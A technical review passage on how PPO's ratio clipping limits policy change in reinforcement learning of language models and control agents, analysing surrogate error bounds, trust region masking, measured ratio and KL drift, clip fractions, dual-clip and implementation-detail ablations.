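The surrogate adds up the effects of single-token changes and leaves out the joint effect of two or more changes in the same response. A response of $T$ tokens contains $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, which is why the length is squared.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical argument for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the maximum total variation (TV) distance between the two policies at any state. At a given state, choosing the token with the new policy instead of the old one can change the expected reward by at most $2\alpha$. The surrogate averages this change over the states the old policy reaches, but it should use the states the new policy reaches.

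To see how far those states can differ, imagine that both policies generate a response from the same random numbers, arranged so that they pick the same token as often as possible. At each token they part with probability at most $\alpha$. By position $t$ they have therefore parted with probability at most $(t-1)\alpha$, which also limits the TV between their distributions over prefixes (the prompt plus the tokens so far). The average of a quantity no larger than $2\alpha$ can differ between the two distributions by at most twice $2\alpha$ times that TV. Adding up the positions gives

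$$|\text{error}| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} 4\alpha^2 (t-1) = 2\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2.$$

This is the penalty that Qi and colleagues derive for undiscounted responses, with a maximum reward of 1.

Li, Liu and colleagues evaluate this error bound for a response of 4,096 tokens and a maximum token KL of 0.0001 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, $\alpha^2$ is then at most 0.00005, so the bound is 1,677, while the maximum reward is 1. The assumed KL is also far stricter than the clip range implies. If every ratio lay between 0.8 and 1.2, $\alpha$ could be 0.1, and the bound would be about 335,000.

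A single maximum over all states makes the result look worse than it needs to when only a few positions have changed. Hu and colleagues state the bound as

$$|\text{error}| \le 2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\Big)^2,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the largest TV at position $t$. Suppose that ten positions in a 4,096-token response have a maximum TV of 0.01 and the rest have none. With $A_{\max} = 1$, this version gives 0.02, and the version with a single maximum gives about 3,355. The error depends on drift summed over the response, which a test on one token at a time doesn't measure.

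A token's position also affects the bound. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the weight of a token's TV in the bound is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In a 1,000-token response, a change at the first token counts 999 times as much as the same change at the 999th, but PPO uses the same clip range at every position. The weight is a worst case because it reflects how many later tokens a change could affect, and a change in the opening phrase may affect none of them.

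Mao and colleagues propose a stricter limit for early tokens and a budget on the average TV of every prefix. A budget of half the single-token limit halves the error bound, but the bound still contains the factor $T(T-1)$, so it grows as fast with length as before.

### Tighter bounds

The classical argument gives a loose bound at this length. With $\alpha$ at about 0.007, its bound on the TV between prefixes reaches 29 by the last token, although TV can never exceed 1. Li, Liu and colleagues obtain smaller bounds by treating this shift more carefully. The figures below are for their example of 4,096 tokens and a maximum token KL of 0.0001 nats. The last column also assumes a maximum token TV of 0.005, somewhat below what Pinsker's inequality allows.

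| Treatment of the shift in prefixes | KL limit only | KL and TV limits |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by $\alpha$ per token, without a cap | 1,677 | 839 |
| Grows by $\alpha$ per token, capped at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker's inequality applied to whole prefixes | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Separate limit on divergence over whole responses | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The bound in the third row holds because KL adds up over tokens and TV grows at most with the square root of KL. The shift by position $t$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$, where $\delta$ is the maximum token KL. At the last token this limit is 0.45 instead of 29, and the whole bound grows with $T^{3/2}$ instead of $T^2$.

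The figures in the last row assume that the KL over whole responses is 0.01 nats, and the figure of 4.1 also assumes that the TV over whole responses is 0.05. A response KL of 0.01 nats averages about 0.0000024 nats per token, roughly a fortieth of the maximum. Without these assumptions, the best figures are 35.0 and 24.7.

Li, Liu and colleagues describe their result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of improvement for long responses. The reduction from 1,677 to 4.1 is large, but 4.1 is still more than four times the maximum reward. Their assumption also limits how much the reward can change. If the two policies' distributions over responses differ by a TV of 0.05, an expected reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.05. The theorem would therefore certify an improvement only if the surrogate gain exceeded 4.1, although the true gain cannot exceed 0.05.

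In general, the margin of error is $4T\alpha$ times the response TV, which gives the 4.1 here. It is smaller than the largest possible change in reward only when $\alpha$ is below $1/(4T)$, about 0.00006 at 4,096 tokens. The bounds could be informative for shorter responses or much smaller updates.

### Average and maximum divergence

All of Li, Liu and colleagues' worst-case bounds contain the maximum divergence over states, which a trainer cannot observe from a batch. They prove that no function of the expected KL over a whole response gives an upper limit on this maximum. Suppose two policies agree everywhere except at one state, where the KL is 1 nat, and the old policy reaches this state with probability $p$. The maximum KL is then 1 nat, but the expected KL over a response is $p$, which can be arbitrarily small.

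The proof is correct, but a large maximum has little effect on expected reward in this construction. The two policies agree until they reach the unusual state, so both reach it with probability $p$, and only responses that pass through it can change in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward therefore changes by at most $p$.

The maximum matters when the new policy also reaches the state more often. A state that the old policy reaches once in 100,000 responses is probably missing from the batch. If small changes at 1,000 earlier tokens multiply to a ratio of 21,000, the new policy reaches that state in about a fifth of its responses, so the policy's change there now affects the reward. An average over the old policy's states would give that state almost no weight. TRPO's mean-KL constraint has the same weakness, although TRPO measures the divergence over all tokens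 at the states it samples.

### Masking does not move the policy back

A mask removes selected terms from the loss so that they contribute no gradient. The clip acts as a token mask in two of its four cases. Li, Liu and colleagues raise two objections to token masks.

The first concerns a case where the clip does not act. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can change which ones are selected. Suppose the inference engine gives a sampled token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9. The ratio is 900, and if the advantage is negative, the clip leaves the gradient at 900 times its normal size. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the ratio about 0.001.) The large ratio comes from numerical error, so the gradient corrects a change that training never made.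 At any one state, a token with a probability of 0.001 is drawn once in a thousand times on average, but a batch contains many tokens.

Their second objection would apply even to a mask that caught every such token. The maximum KL depends on the two policies, not on which tokens contribute to the loss, so masking doesn't reduce it, and a theorem that requires a small maximum KL still doesn't apply. Hu and colleagues make the related point that after a trainer masks one token, the remaining tokens still have the same contexts, including any that the new policy would seldom produce.

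Both groups conclude that a trainer should drop whole responses. Li, Liu and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which computes the KL at every token of a response and discards the response if any value exceeds a threshold.

But discarding a response doesn't move the policies closer together either, as Li, Liu and colleagues concede. Their guarantee assumes that the KL is below the threshold at every state the policies can reach. If so, the mask never rejects anything. Otherwise, the error bound doesn't hold for the full surrogate or the masked one. They therefore give the mask a more modest role, as a check on the assumption and as protection against destructive gradients from outliers.

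The paper recommends keeping the share of accepted responses above 70%. But the method computes the KL exactly, so a single rejected response proves that the maximum KL exceeds the threshold. At an acceptance rate of 70%, the theorem's assumption is therefore already false, and the theorem does not apply.

They also derive a guarantee that drops the assumption:

$$\text{true change} \ge L_{\text{masked}} - B - \rho - D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{response}}.$$

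Here $L_{\text{masked}}$ is the surrogate over accepted responses, $B$ bounds its error on those responses, $\rho$ is the share of responses that the mask rejects, and the last term is the TV over whole responses. Rejecting 30% of responses loosens the guarantee by 0.3 when rewards range from 0 to 1. If the mask instead accepts responses in which every token's log-ratio has magnitude at most $\tau$, $B$ needs no global assumption, but it contains factors $e^{(T-t)\tau}-1$, which again compound over the remaining tokens. At $\tau = 0.01$ with 1,000 tokens to go, this factor is about 22,000.

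Masks may still keep the divergence lower over many training steps than it would otherwise be, because a masked term no longer pushes the policies further apart. These theorems don't cover that effect, since they take the two policies as given and don't describe how training changes them.

### A bound on average TV

Qi and colleagues prove a second bound for undiscounted responses, which avoids both the maximum and the square of the length. Let $\bar D$ be the expected sum of the token-level TVs over a response. They call it the average TV, although it is a sum over tokens averaged over responses. With $\xi$ as the largest absolute reward, their two bounds are

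$$\text{true change} \ge L' - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{true change} \ge L' - 4\,\xi\,\bar D,$$

where $L'$ is the surrogate's estimate of the change. The proofs share their first half. At each token, the error is at most the size of the change there times the TV between the two policies' continuations. For the first bound, Qi and colleagues limit the second factor by $\alpha$ times the number of remaining tokens. For the second, they use only the fact that TV never exceeds 1.

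They describe the second bound as tighter for long responses and closer to the token-level control that PPO applies. It is often much smaller than the first, but it can never certify an improvement. The surrogate's estimate is the expected sum of $R\,(r_t-1)$ over tokens, and $R$ is at most $\xi$ in size. Since the average of $|r_t-1|$ at a state is twice the TV there,

$$L' \le 2\,\xi\,\bar D.$$

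The penalty is twice the largest possible surrogate gain, so the right-hand side of the second bound is at most $-2\,\xi\,\bar D$, which is negative for any change in the policy.

The second bound therefore only limits how far the expected reward can fall, and a simpler argument limits it at least as tightly. Qi and colleagues prove, as a lemma, that the TV over whole responses is at most $\bar D$. The expected reward can change by at most $2\,\xi$ times that TV, so it can fall by at most $2\,\xi\,\bar D$, whatever the value of the surrogate. For 1,000-token responses with an average TV of 0.0001 per token and a maximum reward of 1, $\bar D$ is 0.1. The surrogate gain is then at most 0.2 and the penalty is 0.4, so the second bound can at best limit the fall in reward to 0.2, which the lemma already does.

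The first bound can guarantee improvement only for very small updates. Since $\bar D$ is at most $T\alpha$, the surrogate's gain can exceed the penalty only if $\alpha$ is below $1/(T-1)$. This limit is about 0.001 for 1,000 tokens and 0.00024 for 4,096, far below the 0.1 that a perfect clip would allow.

### Repeated updates

All these results compare the new policy with the old policy of a single round. Each round resets the old policy, so the clipped objective does not measure how far earlier rounds moved the model.

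Suppose each round of updates keeps the total variation (TV) distance between the old and new policies to at most 0.1 at every state. By the triangle inequality, the TV distance between the initial policy and the policy after ten rounds is at most 1. TV distance can never exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. A policy can reach the bound without breaking the limit in any round. For example, a token that starts with probability 1 and loses 0.1 in each round has probability zero after ten rounds.

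A limit of 0.8 to 1.2 on every token's ratio is slightly stricter, since a token's probability can then never fall to exactly zero. But ratios multiply across rounds just as they do across tokens. Ten rounds can raise a token's probability by a factor of 6.2 or cut it to 11% of its original value. Fifty rounds can raise it by a factor of about 9,100 if it started low enough. Hu and colleagues' longest run, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, has 6,000 updates, each on a new batch.

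In asynchronous training, this accumulation can affect a single batch. Hu and colleagues train on responses sampled from weights about four or eight updates old. If each update moved the policy by a TV distance of up to 0.1, the current policy could differ from the one that generated a response by up to 0.4 or 0.8 before training on it. The ratio includes this difference only if its denominator is the original sampling probability.

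How quickly the drift builds up depends on whether successive updates move the policy in the same direction. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance. With the same clip range, ten updates of 0.0002 nats each in the same direction give a total KL of about 0.02 nats, a hundred times that of one update. If the directions are unrelated, the total is closer to 0.002 nats, and if later updates undo earlier ones, it can be close to zero.

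## Measurements of how far policies move while the clip is on

The proofs show that clipping permits large policy changes, but not how large the changes are in real training runs. Researchers first measured this in simulated control tasks, where a policy moves a virtual robot by choosing the force at each joint. These policies are small networks that draw each action from a normal distribution, so the exact KL divergence at any state is easy to compute. For language models, most measurements are clip fractions and ratios of sampled tokens, which describe the change less completely.

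### Ratios in control tasks

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, trained PPO on Humanoid, a task in which a simulated body learns to walk, and recorded the largest ratio in the batch at every 25th update. This maximum regularly exceeded the top of the clip range. The same happened with PPO-M, a minimal version that keeps the clip but drops PPO's code-level optimizations, such as reward scaling and learning-rate annealing, which are not part of its core objective. Measurements on data the agents had not trained on looked nearly identical.

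Wang and colleagues trained PPO on six control tasks with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, running each task ten times, and compared the policy at the end of each round with the old policy. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of the sampled actions ended the round with a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task according to their results section, but on almost every task according to their analysis section.

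Fairly small KL divergences can produce figures like these, even though the figures suggest a large policy change. If an update shifts the mean of a normal distribution by $d$ standard deviations without changing its width, the KL divergence is $d^2/2$. The logarithm of a sampled action's ratio is also normally distributed, with mean $-d^2/2$ and standard deviation $d$. The table assumes the same shift at every state and a batch of 2,048 actions, a common size in these experiments.

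| KL at every state (nats) | Ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 | Typical largest ratio in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 1.2 |
| 0.02 | 31% | 1.9 |
| 0.07 | 59% | 3.3 |

So 30% of ratios can lie outside the range with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats, roughly the most that a strict limit on every ratio would allow. A largest ratio of 4 would require a divergence of about 0.1 nats at every state, which would put about 65% of ratios outside the range. If the share outside was nearer 30%, the policy must have moved much further at some states, or in some rounds, than in others.

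Wang and colleagues' finding that the rest of the batch pushed ratios outward in 25% to 45% of cases can also be read more favourably to clipping. If these cases are all actions whose own gradient the clip had already removed, as their theorem requires, then in the other 55% to 75% the rest of the batch, acting through shared weights, pulled the ratio back or left it alone. The percentages exclude the effect of momentum and don't account for how far each ratio moved.

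### KL divergence in control tasks

Engstrom and colleagues measured the mean KL divergence between successive policies on Humanoid. For both PPO and PPO-M, it stayed low compared with 0.07 nats, the limit they had set for TRPO on that task. The largest ratios still fell outside the clip range in all three methods. This is unsurprising because, as the table above shows, even a uniform KL divergence of 0.07 nats typically comes with a ratio above 3 somewhere in the batch.

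The result for PPO-M reversed a 2018 finding by largely the same researchers. Ilyas and colleagues had found that PPO kept the mean KL small and PPO-M did not, and had concluded that code-level optimizations, not the clip, maintained the trust region. In the 2020 paper, the researchers thank a colleague for finding a bug in the initial implementation of PPO and TRPO, but they do not say whether the bug explains the change. The two versions still differed somewhat in the 2020 runs, where PPO-M's mean KL rose over training while PPO's peaked about halfway through and then fell.

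Engstrom and colleagues tuned all these agents by grid search, which for PPO covered the clip range and the learning-rate schedule, among other things. A setting that let the policy jump too far would probably have scored badly and been discarded. The low KL was therefore measured at settings already chosen because they worked, and it doesn't show that the clip would keep KL low at an arbitrary learning rate. A well-chosen learning rate could account for much of the result by itself.

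Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the clip, because they also trained PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and list a single learning rate for these tasks. The largest ratios and KL divergences were much higher at 0.6 than at 0.2, and the largest KL at a sampled state could reach 40 nats. Keeping every ratio between 0.4 and 1.6 would have limited that KL to about 0.22 nats. So the clip range affects how far the policy moves, but at 0.6 the largest KL was up to about 180 times what a strict limit on the ratios would have allowed.

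They also report larger changes with no clip. This comparison is harder to interpret because they describe the version without a clip as equivalent to A2C, an older algorithm that normally takes one gradient step per batch. PPO without the clip would be a different algorithm if it still took many steps per batch. The comparison with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ is better evidence for an effect of the clip.

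A low mean can also hide large changes at a few states. In the 2018 experiments, TRPO kept its mean KL within the limit, but the largest KL at a single state was several orders of magnitude above it. Wang and colleagues found that PPO's largest KL also grew during training, so early measurements may understate later changes.

### Whether the surrogate stayed reliable

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate objective predicted the true reward. They moved an agent's weights along the direction of its next update. At each point, they computed the surrogate and estimated the true reward from about a million state-action pairs.

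Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward agreed fairly well. Later, with updates computed from the usual 2,000 or so samples, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, but PPO's and PPO-M's updates were still consistently in directions that lowered the true reward.

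This is a more direct failure than a ratio of 4, because the surrogate was misleading within a single update. The cause may be inaccurate advantage estimates rather than distance from the old policy. The surrogate depends on these estimates, which came from value networks that were often wrong. On Walker2d, for example, their predictions were off by about 50%. These experiments also come from the 2018 paper, so the bug may have affected them.

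### Representation collapse

Because the network uses the same weights for different actions, an update for one action can change the ratio of another. The effect is stronger when the network stops distinguishing between states. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla and colleagues (2024) studied this in PPO agents on Atari games and simulated robots. They tracked the agent's representation of each state, meaning the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Over long training runs, the representations of different states varied along fewer and fewer directions, and the agents' performance eventually collapsed.

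When two states have nearly parallel representations, the network can hardly change its policy in one without changing it in the other. If the clip stops the gradient for an action in the first state, the gradient for an unclipped action in the second still changes the policy in both. Moalla and colleagues found that the clip limited policy change less effectively as the representation deteriorated.

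They also added a penalty on changes in the representation, which reduced the performance collapse. This supports their view that the representation contributes to the problem. But these agents were small networks that learned from scratch, and a pretrained language model starts with a far richer representation. The experiments don't show whether language models lose enough of it during reinforcement learning to weaken the clip.

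### Why few language model tokens reach the clip

Clip fractions in language model training are usually low, mainly because most sampled tokens already have a high probability. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, tokens with a starting probability above about 0.83 can never reach the upper edge of the clip range. *DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports that during training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after about 60 steps. The share was 97% after about 100 steps and continued to rise.

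A measurement by Qi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In a run that used a learned reward model instead of checked answers, the 20 most likely tokens held an average of 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of tokens lie in a region where clipping never happens, but this is true only of the upper edge of the clipping range. A token with an old probability of 0.95 and a negative advantage loses its gradient once its probability falls below 0.76. In GRPO, this can happen to the confident tokens of any below-average response, but only after they have lost this much probability within a round.

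A low clip fraction is therefore weak evidence of a small policy change. Suppose that at every state the old policy gives the leading token a probability of 0.95 and the new policy gives it 0.80, with the other tokens growing in proportion. The leading token's ratio is 0.84, which is inside the clip range. The other tokens have a ratio of 4, but they make up only 5% of the samples, and the clip affects only those with a positive advantage, so the clip fraction is at most 5%. The TV is still 0.15 at every state, and the KL divergence is about 0.094 nats per token, or 94 nats over a 1,000-token response.

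The timing of the measurement lowers the figure further. Yang and colleagues generated batches of 512 and updated the model on minibatches of 32, which makes 16 gradient steps per round, and they averaged the clip fraction over those steps. Each token is tested before its gradient step, and no test follows the last one. If the policy moves steadily, the average token is therefore tested before half of the round's movement has happened. Wang and colleagues measured ratios after the round ended and counted every ratio outside the range. Both choices make their percentages higher than a clip fraction from the same run would be.

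Clip fractions also depend on the bounds the developer chooses. Yang and colleagues' own method, which widens the range for rare tokens, had a clip fraction about a tenth of GRPO's or DAPO's. A wider range can lower the clip fraction even if the policy moves further. They also ran GSPO, which clips whole responses using the geometric mean of their token ratios, with bounds only 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above 1. Its clip fraction averaged more than 11% on the 7-billion-parameter model and more than 15% on a 14-billion-parameter one. These percentages don't show that GSPO moved the policy further than GRPO, because the two methods apply very different thresholds to different quantities.

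The clip fraction can rise or fall over training even within one method. Under GRPO, it rose for Yang and colleagues' two smaller models and fell for the two larger ones. Under DAPO, it rose for all four. A rise could reflect larger updates, more low-probability tokens or a growing mismatch between the trainer and the inference engine. Telling these apart requires measuring divergence as well.

### Which tokens the clip stops

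The clip mostly removes the gradients of tokens the model was uncertain about. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using GRPO with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28, and recorded which tokens lost their gradients to clipping. Most had a probability below about 0.15 under the policy that sampled them. Many also came from high-entropy states, where the model had several plausible ways to continue.

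Qi and colleagues then listed the 50 tokens whose updates the clip stopped most often at step 50 of a run with a 4-billion-parameter model. In above-average responses, these included "Wait", "Next", "Since" and "Instead", along with digits and mathematical symbols. In below-average responses, they included "Wait", "However", "Thus" and "So". They argue that much of the reasoning depends on these tokens, so stopping their updates slows learning in both directions.

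The lists support this less strongly than the probabilities do, because they rank tokens by how often the clip stopped them, which favours common tokens. "The", "to", "in" and the digit 1, all frequent in mathematical text, also appear in both lists. Showing that the clip singles out reasoning words would require the share of each word's occurrences that it stopped. Still, it is plausible that words like "Wait" often have a low probability, because they open a new line of thought where the model could easily have continued differently.

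A token that starts at a probability of 0.15 reaches the clip's upper ratio limit of 1.28 at 0.192, a gain of about 0.04. Most of the tokens clipped in above-average responses started below 0.15, so they reached the limit after a smaller gain. Shared weights and momentum can move a token's probability further after it is clipped, but the clip acts mainly on tokens that account for a small part of the total variation.

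### The tail of the ratio distribution

A few ratios go far beyond the clip range. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026), which proposes extra bounds on the ratio, reports that the ratio in GRPO training averaged 1.0002 but exceeded 1.2 for 0.215% of tokens and reached a maximum of about 40.

The ratios always average 1 under the old policy, so their mean is a useful check that the computation works, but it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved.

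If the log-ratios followed the normal distribution used for the control tasks, 0.215% of ratios above 1.2 would imply a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats, and a ratio of 40 would be more than 50 standard deviations from the mean. The language model's changes were therefore very uneven, with most token probabilities barely changing and a few changing by a large factor. The effect of those few on the policy depends on their starting probabilities. A fortyfold rise adds only 0.0039 to a probability of 0.0001, but 0.78 to a probability of 0.02.

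If a token has a ratio of 40 and a negative advantage, the clip does not limit its gradient with respect to the log-probability, which is 40 times its starting size. The effect on the network can be larger still, because a rare token's log-probability is more sensitive to its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Raising a token's logit slightly raises its log-probability in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. This factor is 0.05 for a typical token at 0.95 and nearly 1 for a token that has risen from 0.0001 to 0.004. With equal advantages, the rare token's gradient on its own logit is therefore about 800 times that of a typical token whose ratio is near 1.

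Dual-clip, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2020 for agents that play a video game, limits this effect. For tokens with a negative advantage it changes the objective to

$$\max\big(\min(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t),\ c\,A_t\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant above 1. Once the ratio exceeds $c$, the objective is flat and the gradient is zero. Yang and colleagues used a limit of 10 for negative advantages in their DAPO runs, so a token with a ratio of 40 would contribute nothing.

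Dual-clip limits the damage one token's extreme gradient can do to the shared weights, but it also removes the gradient that would pull that token's probability back towards the old policy. A token with a ratio of 9.9 gets a gradient 9.9 times the normal size, while one with a ratio of 10.1 gets none.

The four-sided bound in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* also covers the last of PPO's four cases, a positive advantage with a low ratio.

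| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | Dual-clip | Four-sided bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | High | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |
| Positive | Low | Unbounded | Unbounded | Bounded |
| Negative | High | Unbounded | Bounded | Bounded |
| Negative | Low | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |

The new bound should matter less for stability than the one dual-clip adds. When the ratio for a token with positive advantage falls to 0.05, its gradient is already a twentieth of its starting size, so the bound removes only a small gradient. However, that remaining gradient would have pushed the token's probability back up.

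The two extra bounds need to be far enough outside the ordinary edges of 0.8 and 1.2 that ordinary tokens can still recover. If both sat at those edges, the four-sided bound would be the same as clipping without the minimum, which failed on every control task that Wang and colleagues tried. They measured what probably explains the failure: without the minimum, many more actions ended a round outside the range on the wrong side, with good actions less likely and bad ones more likely than before.

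*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* reports a final entropy of about 0.39 with the four-sided bound and about 0.036 with standard GRPO. These figures measure how uncertain the final policies are, not how far either policy moved in an update. The comparison also changes more than one bound, so it can't show which of them preserved the entropy.

The lower figure does help explain clip fractions. A state whose most likely token has a probability below 0.83 has an entropy of at least 0.45 nats. If the average entropy is 0.036 nats, at most 8% of states can be this uncertain. In all the others, the most likely token's probability ratio can no longer reach the upper edge of the clip range, and the policy rarely samples any other token. The clip fraction at the upper edge would then be low because the policy had become nearly deterministic, even if the probabilities of the few remaining uncertain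 tokens were still changing quickly.

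## Whether implementation details matter more than clipping in control tasks

Engstrom and colleagues measured low KL divergences on Humanoid in tuned agents, so something other than the clip may have kept the divergences low. They also tested what PPO needs to achieve high rewards by switching parts of the standard code on and off, combining that code with TRPO's step rule, and removing the clip.

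### What the standard code adds

Engstrom and colleagues compared OpenAI's standard PPO code with the published algorithm and listed nine code-level optimizations that the 2017 paper barely describes or omits. All nine could limit policy change, some only indirectly.

| Optimization | What the code does | How it could limit policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far value estimates move from their previous values | Steadier advantages |
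| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum | Steadier advantages |
| Orthogonal initialization | Starts each layer from an orthogonal matrix with its own scale | A small last layer damps changes in earlier layers |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers Adam's learning rate during training, on some tasks | Smaller steps |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards to a range such as −10 to 10 | Less influence for one extreme reward |
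| Observation normalization | Rescales inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 | No single input dominates the output |
| Observation clipping | Cuts inputs to a range, usually −10 to 10 | Less influence for outliers |
| Tanh activations | Keep each hidden unit's output between −1 and 1 | Weight changes in the last layer have a bounded effect |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the length of the gradient vector at 0.5 | Less influence for one unusual minibatch |

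Of the implementation details, learning-rate annealing affects policy change most directly. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in parameters, so halving Adam's learning rate cuts the KL from a given series of steps to about a quarter, as long as the steps keep their directions.

The policy networks in these experiments have only two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, whose outputs lie between -1 and 1. If one step changes every last-layer weight by 0.0003, a common learning rate, the mean of an action therefore moves by at most about 0.02. For an action with a standard deviation of 1, that is a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats. But a hundred such steps in the same direction could move the mean by about 2 standard deviations, for a KL divergence of about 2 nats.

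The benefit of reward scaling may have little to do with step size, because Adam divides out much of the gradient's scale and many implementations also normalize the advantages in each batch. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) found that scaling more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, and that scaling by a constant worked as well as scaling by the running standard deviation. They suggest that scaling brings rewards to the same scale as the value network's initial outputs, which matters because the advantage compares the two. If so, reward scaling helps mainly by improving the advantage estimates.

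### Sixteen configurations with the clip on

Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d with all 16 on-off combinations of the first four optimizations in the table. For each combination, they tried a grid of learning rates with five random seeds and kept the rate with the best average reward. Their computing budget did not allow a full ablation of more than four optimizations.

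Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each had a large effect, and the highest rewards in the grid required all three. Engstrom and colleagues don't list value clipping among the important details. A later and much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold tested.

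Every configuration in the ablation kept the ratio clip, so the ablation shows that the clip alone is not enough for PPO's best results on these tasks, but not whether it is necessary.

### Changing the step rule and the code separately

In their main comparison, Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, each with and without the optimizations. PPO-M has the clip but not the optimizations, and TRPO+ is TRPO with the optimizations. A fifth variant, PPO-NoClip, has the optimizations but no clip. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The table gives mean rewards with 95% confidence intervals.

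| Agent | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-M | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
| TRPO | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |
| PPO-NoClip | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 831 (798–869) |

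The first four agents give two estimates of the effect of changing the step rule, and two of the effect of adding the optimizations.

| Difference in mean reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO minus TRPO+ | 242 | 47 | −224 |
| PPO-M minus TRPO | −56 | 99 | 88 |
| PPO minus PPO-M | 557 | 371 | 132 |
| TRPO+ minus TRPO | 259 | 423 | 444 |

Engstrom and colleagues take the larger absolute value in each pair. Measured this way, changing the step rule makes a difference of 242, 99 and 224 points on the three tasks, and changing the code details makes a difference of 557, 421 (423 from the printed means for Hopper) and 444. They conclude that the code details account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

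This result does not depend on taking the larger value in each pair. If we average the absolute values instead, the average effect is 149, 73 and 156 points for the step rule and 408, 397 and 288 for the optimizations. Neither step rule is consistently better, since TRPO+ beats PPO on Humanoid by a wide margin.

Humanoid is a partial exception. The optimizations add 132 points to PPO there, less than the 224 points that separate PPO from TRPO+. Differences in tuning may explain some of the 224-point gap. Engstrom and colleagues searched over the optimizations for TRPO+ but used the ones in OpenAI's code for PPO, and they also gave TRPO+ a schedule for its KL limit.

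The comparison shows that the choice between clipping and TRPO's constraint on mean KL divergence matters less than the surrounding code. It provides little evidence about whether a policy needs a limit at all, because TRPO applies its constraint at every update and so all four agents have some mechanism for discouraging large changes. Only the results for PPO-NoClip, which uses neither mechanism, show what happens without one.

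### PPO without the clip

PPO-NoClip is PPO with $\varepsilon$ set to $10^{32}$, so clipping never takes effect. Like PPO, it makes ten passes over each batch of 2,048 actions. It scored 3% higher than PPO on Humanoid and 6% lower on Hopper, both with overlapping intervals. It scored 13% lower on Walker2d, where the intervals do not overlap.

Engstrom and colleagues write that the two agents differ little, which is too strong for Walker2d, and that the clip is not necessary for high performance. They also describe PPO-NoClip as uniformly better than PPO-M. This is true of the means, but the intervals on Walker2d overlap.

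The second statement holds on at least two of the three tasks, but the tuned learning rates suggest why.

| Task | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-NoClip | PPO's rate divided by PPO-NoClip's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0000725 | 5.5 |
| Hopper | 0.0003 | 0.00017 | 0.00006 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 0.00015 | 0.00009 | 0.00002 | 7.5 |

The learning rates selected for PPO-NoClip were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for PPO. If the weights followed the same path at these lower rates, the KL divergence over a round would be 25 to 56 times smaller. The real reduction is probably less, because PPO's clip removes many samples from the gradient partway through a round, while PPO-NoClip uses every sample throughout. Even so, a lower learning rate can partly replace the clip in limiting policy change.

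The search for PPO-NoClip covered the code-level optimizations as well as the learning rate, and the final settings also differ from PPO's in the entropy bonus, gradient cap and advantage estimation. PPO did not get as broad a search. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that PPO with a free choice of $\varepsilon$ includes PPO-NoClip as a special case, so an equally broad search might have raised PPO's scores too.

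The original ablation by Schulman and colleagues had the opposite bias. They searched over $\varepsilon$ and KL penalty strength but used the same remaining settings for every version, including the one with neither clipping nor a penalty. That version's average score of −0.39 also depends heavily on one task, HalfCheetah, where it did much worse than a random policy. If it scored at least as well as a random policy on the other six tasks, its normalized score on HalfCheetah must have been about −2.7 or lower.

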